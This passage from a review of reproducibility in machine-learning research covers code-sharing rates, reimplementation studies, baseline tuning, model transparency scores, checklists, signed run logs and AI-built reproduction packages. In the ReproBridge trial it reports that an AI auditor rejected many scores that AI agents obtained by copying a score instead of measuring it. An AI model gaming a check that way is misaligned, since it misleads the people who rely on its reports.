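| ICLR | 47% | 50% | 49% | 45% | 52% | 51% |
| ICML | 30% | 40% | 40% | 39% | 42% | 44% |
| NeurIPS | 37% | 43% | 47% | 36% | 46% | 49% |
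| All five | 38% | 44% | – | 39% | 47% | 47% |

Counts by Hicsonmez and colleagues show that at every conference in 2025, a smaller share of papers released training code. They conclude that code sharing declined at every conference, but at ICML the share of papers with either training or test code rose slightly, from 43.7% in 2024 to 44.5% in 2025. Across all five conferences, that share was about the same in 2025 as in 2023. More authors now seem to release only the code for running or testing a finished model. Only about a fifth of the 2025 papers came with trained weights.

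The NeurIPS figures for 2025 look unreliable. The researchers could not download the repositories linked from 39% of that year's papers, compared with 21% the year before. They also counted 1,927 papers with training code, 2,079 with test code, and 2,608 with at least one kind. That last number is suspiciously large, because in earlier years nearly every paper with one kind also had the other. Without NeurIPS, the share of papers with training code still falls, from 45% in 2023 to 40% in 2025.

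The team adjusted its prompt until the language model's answers matched human judgement on 100 papers. It reports that the remaining errors slightly overstate how many papers have code.

### Reimplementing papers without their code

An older study, *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019), tested whether papers alone contained enough information through attempts to implement 255 of them without looking at the authors' code. The papers dated from 1984 to 2017, and Raff had chosen them out of interest over six years of work, not at random.

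Raff counted an attempt as successful if his own code confirmed at least 75% of a paper's claims. For comparisons with other algorithms, the new method had to keep at least 90% of the rankings reported for it. If neither test applied, scores within 10% of the published ones were enough. By these standards, 162 papers (63.5%) were reproducible. The 70.3% for ICML counts single scores and relies on released code, so the two figures are not comparable.

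Raff then recorded 26 features of each paper and tested which were associated with reproducibility. A paper counted as specifying its hyperparameters if the main text gave either the final values for each data set or the selection method and the range searched. Papers that met this standard were more often reproducible (p = 0.000008). With 26 tests, one or two features would probably pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance, but this p-value is far below it. The association does not prove that listing hyperparameters makes a paper reproducible, because authors who list them may also write more careful papers.

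The availability of code had no significant association with success. Raff never looked at the code, so this suggests only that papers with code were not much easier to implement from the text, not that code is useless to people who read it. Readability had the strongest association, but Raff measured it by how many readings a working implementation took, so it partly measures success itself. Help from authors also mattered. Hicsonmez and colleagues note that the success rate was 85% when authors helped, which suggests that many papers lacked details their authors could supply.

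Raff found no association between a paper's year of publication and successful reproduction, so the study provides no evidence that papers were becoming less reproducible. Most of the papers in the study date from 2000 or later, and it ended before diffusion models became common. Raff tried to reproduce each paper's main claims and did not set out to check whether its authors had tuned their baselines fairly.

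### How papers document the tuning of baselines

Shehzad and Jannach (2023), in *Everyone's a Winner! On Hyperparameter Tuning of Recommendation Models*, examined the 2022 proceedings of five conferences and found 21 papers that proposed new algorithms for recommending items from records of users' past choices. Only two gave the hyperparameter search ranges, the search procedure and the final values for every method, including the baselines, on every data set. One of those two did not share its code.

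Six of the 21 papers gave no information about the baselines' hyperparameters or tuning. Seven listed some values but not the ranges or how the authors had chosen them. Four relied on default settings or values from the original papers, and four gave a single set of values despite using several data sets. One paper kept the size of the learned representations the same for all models "for fair comparison". Shehzad and Jannach object that this size is itself a hyperparameter, and that one value can suit some models better than others.

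Code did not fill these gaps. Twelve papers linked to a repository, but two links led to empty or missing pages. None of the ten working repositories contained the baselines or the tuning code, which the CFGAN replication also found missing.

Poor documentation does not prove poor tuning, because researchers may have tuned the baselines carefully and cut the details to save space. Shehzad and Jannach admit that some of their own earlier papers had the same gaps. The sample is also small and comes from one field. But in 19 of the 21 papers, a reader could not fully check whether the comparison was fair.

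To show what could go wrong, Shehzad and Jannach ran seven neural recommendation models on three data sets, with and without tuning. The untuned versions used arbitrary hyperparameter values from the same ranges they later searched. They tuned each model with 10 to 50 trials of an automated search, running fewer trials for slower models. The table gives NDCG, where higher is better, and includes a simple method that recommends the most popular items to everyone.

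| Data set | Best tuned model | Worst tuned model | Best untuned model | Most popular items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M (films) | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.162 |
| Amazon Digital Music | 0.056 | 0.008 | 0.003 | 0.013 |
| Epinions (trust between users) | 0.149 | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.045 |

On all three data sets, the lowest-scoring tuned model beat the highest-scoring untuned one. A researcher proposing any of the seven models could therefore tune only that model and report a win over the other six on every data set. Tuning also changed the ranking of the models. On MovieLens, the variational autoencoder Mult-VAE scored 0.006 and ranked last without tuning, but scored 0.294 and ranked second with it.

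The experiment shows that such a result is possible, but it doesn't measure how large the effect is in practice. Every untuned model did worse than recommending the most popular items, so an attentive reviewer would have noticed a problem if the table had included that baseline. Published default settings would often do better than arbitrary values. Shehzad and Jannach point out that the ranking of the tuned models is not reliable either, because they searched only until they had made their point. EASE R, the linear model that beat CFGAN, would have come first on all three data sets. It has only one important hyperparameter, and even with a random value it would have ranked near the middle of the tuned models.

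### Commercial generative models

Companies that sell access to generative models disclose much less than most conference papers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators of what they make public. The average score was about 41. IBM scored highest, with 95. The image-generation company Midjourney and the chatbot Grok's developer, xAI, scored lowest, with 14 each.

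The companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used for training, and how people use the models and the effects of that use. Of the Index's 34 indicators on the resources that go into a model, 29 concern data and computing power, so a company's total score is only a rough guide to whether it publishes its architecture, loss weights or learning rates. The evidence on image generators is also limited. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), the Index scored one main model per company, and Midjourney V7 was the only dedicated image generator.

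The average fell from 58 in 2024, but part of the drop comes from changes in the Index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the new edition made several indicators stricter and added companies such as Midjourney and xAI. The researchers also compiled the information for six companies that did not submit their own reports, and companies that prepare their own tend to score higher. Some companies did disclose less, however. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported the amount of computation used to train its model (6 × 10²³ operations), but in 2025 it did not.

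Companies usually publish scores on standard tests, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test data. If one model was trained on some of the test questions and another was not, their scores are not a fair comparison of the methods. Outsiders also cannot retrain a closed model with another loss or give it the same tuning budget as a rival, so they can compare the finished products but cannot determine which design choice made one better.

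A model's released weights reveal much of its architecture, but not the learning rate, the loss weights or how many configurations the company tried. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release weights, yet they averaged 30 on the Index, below the overall average. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open-model releases and found that none included the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

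In the experience of Hicsonmez and colleagues, companies withhold code for legal or security reasons, or to make it harder for competitors to reproduce their work. The researchers find the last reason unconvincing for a scientific paper. Withholding code delays competitors only briefly if the paper has enough detail for others to rebuild the method, and a paper without that detail has little scientific value. This argument is weaker for a company that sells a product and makes no scientific claim, but it applies once the company publishes a table ranking its model above others.

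Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest developers want to avoid the bottom of the Index but have little incentive to reach the top. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs had the three highest scores. They sell mainly to other businesses, so extensive disclosure seems commercially possible in at least that part of the market.

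## Disclosure practices and how well they work

The audits found missing settings, papers that contradict their code, and baselines with undocumented tuning. Proposed remedies range from a form that authors fill in to a package that lets others rerun every experiment. Most help people reproduce a paper's own scores, but few show how hard the authors tuned the baselines.

### Checklists

Authors use a checklist to state which details their paper contains. This mainly helps them avoid forgetting to report a setting, which is the simplest way for one to go missing. NeurIPS (2021) drew on an earlier reproducibility checklist when it introduced its own, and the conference now rejects papers submitted without the checklist.

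In its 2026 paper checklist, NeurIPS asks whether the paper discloses "all the information needed to reproduce the main experimental results". Another question covers training and test details, such as "data splits, hyperparameters, how they were chosen, type of optimizer". Authors answer yes, no or not applicable and justify each answer in a sentence or two. The answers are self-reported, but reviewers see them and NeurIPS publishes them with the paper. A "no" is generally not a reason for rejection.

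None of the questions is about how the authors tuned the baselines. The hyperparameter question could be read to include baselines but does not mention them, so an author who describes only the tuning of the new method can answer yes in good faith. Only the guidance on code mentions baselines, calling for scripts that reproduce "all experimental results for the new proposed method and baselines". A script that runs a baseline at its final settings shows those settings but not whether anyone tried others.

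The question about computing resources comes closest to covering the tuning budget. Authors answering it should say whether the whole project used more compute than the reported experiments, for example on failed runs. But a single total does not show how they divided the compute between methods, and 990 of 1,000 GPU hours could have gone to the new one.

The *Reproducibility Checklist* that NAACL, a language-research conference, used in 2021 is stricter in one respect. It covers "all reported experimental results", which, read literally, includes the baselines. It requires the number of parameters in each model and a validation score for every test score.

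Evidence that checklists improve reporting is weak. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) compares papers accepted after NLP conferences introduced a checklist with 50 earlier papers from EMNLP 2018. Reporting rates were higher after the checklist was introduced, but may then have stopped rising. The comparison probably overstates the checklist's effect, because the earlier rates come from researchers reading the papers, while the later rates come from authors' answers about their own work.

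Authors do not always take care over those answers. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed all 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers at EMNLP 2025. They judged 44.9% of the explanations for a "no" to be poor or in bad faith, often because they were very short or empty. In 6% of the checklists, the answer to a general question contradicted the answers to its sub-questions. These figures cover ethics as well as experiments, so they do not measure how well authors report hyperparameters. Jinnath and Zhao also note that the 2023 study found higher acceptance rates for papers with more "yes" answers, which gives authors a reason to answer "yes".

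Reviewers seem to get limited use from reproducibility checklists. At NeurIPS 2019, 34% of reviewers told Pineau and colleagues that the checklist answers had helped them evaluate a submission.

*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) cites a 2018 survey of 400 AI papers, each of which documented only 20–30% of the variables needed to reproduce it. The survey predates the NeurIPS checklist, so it mainly shows how much papers omitted without checklists, although Keita and Homan present it as a failure of checklists. Their stronger objection is that an author who invented a result can still tick yes for every item on a checklist.

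### Logs and metric checks

Hicsonmez and colleagues propose that authors submit the logs of their main experiments along with the paper. A log is a record that software writes during training, and most teams already keep one. Each submitted log would identify the matching line in the paper's results and give the data set size, model size, training settings, loss over time and final scores. Reviewers would rate each log as consistent with the paper, inconsistent or inconclusive.

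Unlike released code alone, logs show which settings produced a score, so reviewers can check the paper against them. For example, a paper might report 200 epochs on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, while the log shows 100,000 updates with 128 images each. That is 12.8 million images, or 256 epochs, so the model trained for longer than reported.

For a metric check, authors also submit the model's outputs and the code that computes the score, preferably in an online notebook that runs without installation. A reviewer runs the code and compares the score with the one in the paper. This would catch, for example, an FID computed from a different number of images than the paper states. In a small trial with five experienced reviewers, the check took about 5 minutes on average for a short script that used only public libraries and 45 to 60 minutes for a longer one with a custom metric.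 The trial did not measure how many errors the reviewers caught.

Metric checks suit tabular generators well because a generated table is usually a small file. They are harder for image generators. Calculating FID with 50,000 colour images of 256 × 256 pixels requires almost 10 gigabytes of uncompressed data, and NeurIPS limits supplementary files to 100 megabytes. Authors could link to the images instead, or submit only the mean and covariance used in the FID formula. The mean and covariance take up about 17 megabytes, but a reviewer cannot tell from them alone whether they came from the model's images.

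Hicsonmez and colleagues acknowledge that authors could forge the output files, and that logs do not rule out training on test data or manipulating the data set. For comparisons, the larger gap is that even an accurate log of the winning run omits the runs the authors discarded, so readers cannot use it to detect unequal tuning.

### Signed records that count the runs

Keita and Homan propose that software, rather than a paper's authors, record the details of a run. Their program, K-Veritas, monitors the run and stores digital fingerprints of the code, settings and output, along with the reported scores and the hardware's activity. An independent service then signs the record, and changing a single character afterwards invalidates the signature. The software never reads the training data, so the method also works for private data sets.

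The service also registers every run under the observer, including failed and interrupted ones, and the final record includes the total number of runs and the number the authors kept. If researchers ran the baselines under the same observer, a reader could verify that one method had 200 runs and another had one, which isn't possible with a checklist or ordinary log.

Authors can still run experiments outside the observer, as Keita and Homan concede, and the count treats a run that crashes after ten seconds the same as a full trial. The record also omits tuning from earlier projects. A compromised operating system could feed the software false information, or a script could keep the GPU busy while producing invented scores, although Keita and Homan argue that a convincing fake would take almost as much work as real research.

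### Packages for rerunning experiments

Some conferences try to reduce missing and broken code through artifact evaluation, in which volunteers check whether submitted code runs. Keita and Homan describe a study of nearly 750 machine-learning papers from four security conferences over a decade. Only 40% came with code or other materials, and 44% of those ran successfully, so about 18% of the papers had working code. Introducing artifact evaluation committees produced no statistically significant improvement.

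Wang and colleagues tested a more thorough approach, ReproBridge, in which AI agents run a paper's experiments and produce a package containing repaired code, instructions for installing compatible software, a launch script for each experiment, and a guide. The guide lists unclear or contradictory settings, the values the agents chose for them, and the agents' reasons.

The trial used the 1,029 scores that people had reproduced in the ICML audit. Claude Opus 5 built the packages. Four AI models then tried to reproduce the scores in fresh sessions, starting either from the authors' code or from a package. An attempt succeeded if the new score fell within the accepted range and an independent AI auditor confirmed there was no violation, such as copying a score instead of measuring it. The table gives average success rates over three rounds.

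| AI model | With the authors' code | With the package | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.6% | 90.8% | 23.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 91.6% | 19.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.5% | 93.3% | 16.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.2% | 94.7% | 5.5 |
| Average | 76.4% | 92.6% | 16.2 |

The models that did worst with the papers' original code gained most from the packages, which suggests that the packages supplied details the strongest model could often infer without them. Some gains came from fixing errors. In one paper's code, the validation image loader silently gave all 10,000 images the same label. Gemini got a loss of 8.898 with that code and 2.288 with the package, close to the published 2.303.

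The packages also reduced invalid results. In the first round, the auditor rejected 173 of the 869 scores that Gemini matched using the authors' code, but only 6 of the 938 it matched using the packages. A matching score is therefore weak evidence of reproduction unless someone checks how the model obtained it.

To find out which parts mattered, the team removed each in turn and gave the rest to Claude Sonnet 5. This test covered 287 scores from 12 papers.

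| Materials | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Authors' code | 73.9% |
| Files left over from an earlier AI attempt, without a guide | 81.2% |
| Full package | 93.0% |
| Package without the repaired code | 87.8% |
| Package without the installation instructions | 88.5% |
| Package without the guide | 89.2% |
| Package without the launch scripts | 89.9% |

Every removal lowered the success rate, but the ranking of their effects is uncertain because the most and least harmful removals differed by only 2.1 points, or six scores, and the team ran this test once. The difference between the leftover files and the full package is larger and more convincing. It suggests that organising and explaining the work adds something beyond sharing its files, though the leftover files and the full package came from separate attempts.

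Building the packages cost an average of $139.61 per paper in AI model charges, excluding GPU time and human review. The packages made later attempts cheaper, and Wang and colleagues calculate that the savings would cover the construction cost after 8 to 13 rounds, depending on which Claude model did the reproducing. They give no figure for Gemini, which is already cheap to run. With Gemini, the packages saved only $66 per round across all 36 papers, so recovering the $5,026 total would take about 76 rounds.

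A package can also preserve a wrong choice. In the first round, 813 attempts that had failed with the authors' code succeeded with the package, but 136 that had succeeded with the code failed with the package. The trial tested AI agents rather than human readers and, like the audit, left out baselines, so it provides no evidence that such packages make comparisons fairer.

### Records of failed attempts

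*The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "agent-native research artifact" that contains a paper's claims, code and raw results in a form that AI agents can easily use. It also lists each hyperparameter with its search range and the reason for its value, and records failed experiments and abandoned ideas. An AI assistant would collect this information while the researchers work, so they would not have to write it up afterwards.

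Liu and colleagues first measured how much ordinary papers omit. Experts had listed 8,921 requirements for reproducing 23 papers from ICML 2024. The papers fully specified only 45.4% of these requirements, and missing hyperparameters made up 26.2% of the gaps. The team then gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 either the new package or conventional materials (a paper, with its code where available) and asked it 450 questions about these papers and seven research tasks.

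| What the questions covered | Conventional materials | Agent-native package |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stated in the paper | 80.8% | 95.6% |
| Hyperparameters and other settings | 67.8% | 92.6% |
| Failed attempts | 15.7% | 81.4% |
| All questions | 72.4% | 93.7% |

The comparison mixes two effects, because the package was better organised and also contained more information. Liu and colleagues built it partly from the experts' lists, which include settings missing from the papers, but did not give those lists to the other agent. That agent also had no record of failed attempts, which explains its low score on them. The score still shows how little of a search even a capable reader can reconstruct from the finished work.

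The gain in actual reproduction was smaller. On 150 tasks from 15 papers, the success rate rose from 57.4% to 64.4%, with improvement on eight papers, no change on five and a decline on two. The experts' lists also served as the grading criteria, which may have helped the new package. ReproBridge provides stronger evidence because the agents that built its packages never saw the reference scores used for grading. The sizes of the two gains can't be compared because the tasks and scoring differed.

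Full records of a search could be long. In 24,008 runs by AI agents on seven research tasks, failed runs accounted for 90.2% of the cost. Such records may also influence the people or agents who use them. Liu and colleagues found that the records sped up later work but could keep a capable agent from trying something new.

### A reporting sheet for comparisons

A short reporting sheet could put the new method and its baselines side by side, which none of these practices does, by including the same entries for every method in the results table. The example below uses the extensive search by Kindji and colleagues, which produced 48 winning configurations per model, one for each fold of each data set. Where one value cannot describe all 48, the example indicates what the researchers would list in an accompanying file.

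| Entry | TabDDPM | TabSyn | What a reader could not judge without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and parameter count | Diffusion on the table's columns; size of each winning network | Transformer VAE, then diffusion on its latent variables; size of both parts for each winner | Whether a larger network explains the lead |
| All loss terms and effective weights | Every diffusion term, with its written weight and how often training samples each noise level | The same, plus the VAE's reconstruction loss and a β between 0.00001 and 0.01 | What each model learned to minimise |
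| Search space | Ranges for each tuned setting; one encoding of numerical columns | Ranges for each tuned setting; one encoding; limits of β fixed | Whether the search left out good settings for one model |
| Tuning budget | 300 trials; median of 18 minutes on eight GPUs | 100 trials; about two hours on eight GPUs | Whether extra tuning explains the lead |
| Selection metric and data split | Lowest C2ST on validation data; final score on test data | The same, but with a smaller sample of Covertype | Whether both models had the same target and data |
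| Seeds and spread of scores | Median 0.67, middle half 0.63–0.78; training seeds per winner | Median 0.64, middle half 0.59–0.80; training seeds per winner | Whether the gap could be chance |
| Sampling settings | Number of steps and solver for each winner | Number of steps and solver for each winner | Whether one model used more computation to generate rows |

The entries are meant to reveal differences, such as TabDDPM's larger number of trials and TabSyn's longer tuning time, so they do not have to match. If authors copy a baseline's score from another paper, they should copy its entries too and write "unknown" where that paper gives none. Readers can then see that the comparison might be unequal, whereas they could take a missing row to mean that everything was the same.

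Researchers should also publish the validation score of every trial, in the order they ran them. With random search, the scores are enough to calculate a budget curve. The order matters when a search learns from earlier trials, as TabDDPM's did. The first 100 of its 300 trials would show roughly what TabDDPM had achieved at TabSyn's trial count, without any new training. Each search gives only one such result, but the average over all 48 searches would be fairly reliable.

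### Objections to fuller disclosure

Filling in the sheet takes little work if researchers keep records as they go, since logging software can supply parameter counts, settings and running times. Sharing code may also bring more citations. Hicsonmez and colleagues found that papers with public code had, on average, more than twice as many citations as papers without it, although popular topics might attract both code and citations. Fuller packages cost more. At ReproBridge's average cost, packages for all 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 would cost about $740,000, though theoretical papers would not need one.

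Disclosure does not reduce the compute needed to tune baselines. A small team may be unable to run even ten trials of a large image generator. The team can write "default settings, one trial" on its disclosure sheet and limit its claims accordingly, but readers still won't know which method is better when both are well tuned.

Companies may object that their settings are trade secrets. Logs and metric checks can still help because neither requires the training code, and a signed record can prove that a score came from a particular run without revealing the settings. But readers cannot judge the comparison while the settings are hidden, and a fingerprint of a loss weight does not reveal its value. A company could still publish the number of trials, the selection rule and the spread of scores for every method. If it withholds those too, its results can support a claim about its product but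 not about the method behind it. NeurIPS currently allows researchers to withhold proprietary code. Hicsonmez and colleagues suggest that an independent server could run confidential code, but consider this too expensive and complicated for the near future.

Page limits are a weaker objection, because NeurIPS (2026) allows nine pages for the main text and does not count appendices or the checklist. This leaves room for the sheet and a full list of settings, and authors can put every trial's score in a supplementary file. Reviewers may still not read the appendix, but a sentence in the main text giving each method's tuning budget would at least help them know where to look.

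A published search space can still favour one method, and this complaint is harder to answer. Researchers can reduce the risk by choosing the ranges before they see any results and asking the baselines' creators to comment on them. They should also report where the winning values fall within those ranges. TVAE's winning loss weights, for instance, were mostly the two highest values tried, so a higher weight might have worked better. But no test can prove that two ranges are equally generous when the methods have different hyperparameters.

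Equal time budgets can penalise large models, as happened when a 20-minute limit left TabSyn's training unfinished. Giving every model the same number of complete training runs avoids this, but gives larger models more compute. The best solution is to plot each method's best score so far against both the number of trials and the total compute, so readers can choose the comparison that fits their resources.

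That reply fails for models so expensive that their developers can do only one full training run. Tuning smaller versions is cheaper, but the results may not hold at full size. In Improved MeanFlow, for example, the new training objective accounted for a different share of the gain at each model size. When two such expensive models are compared, nobody can tell how much better either would have been with other settings, even with complete disclosure.
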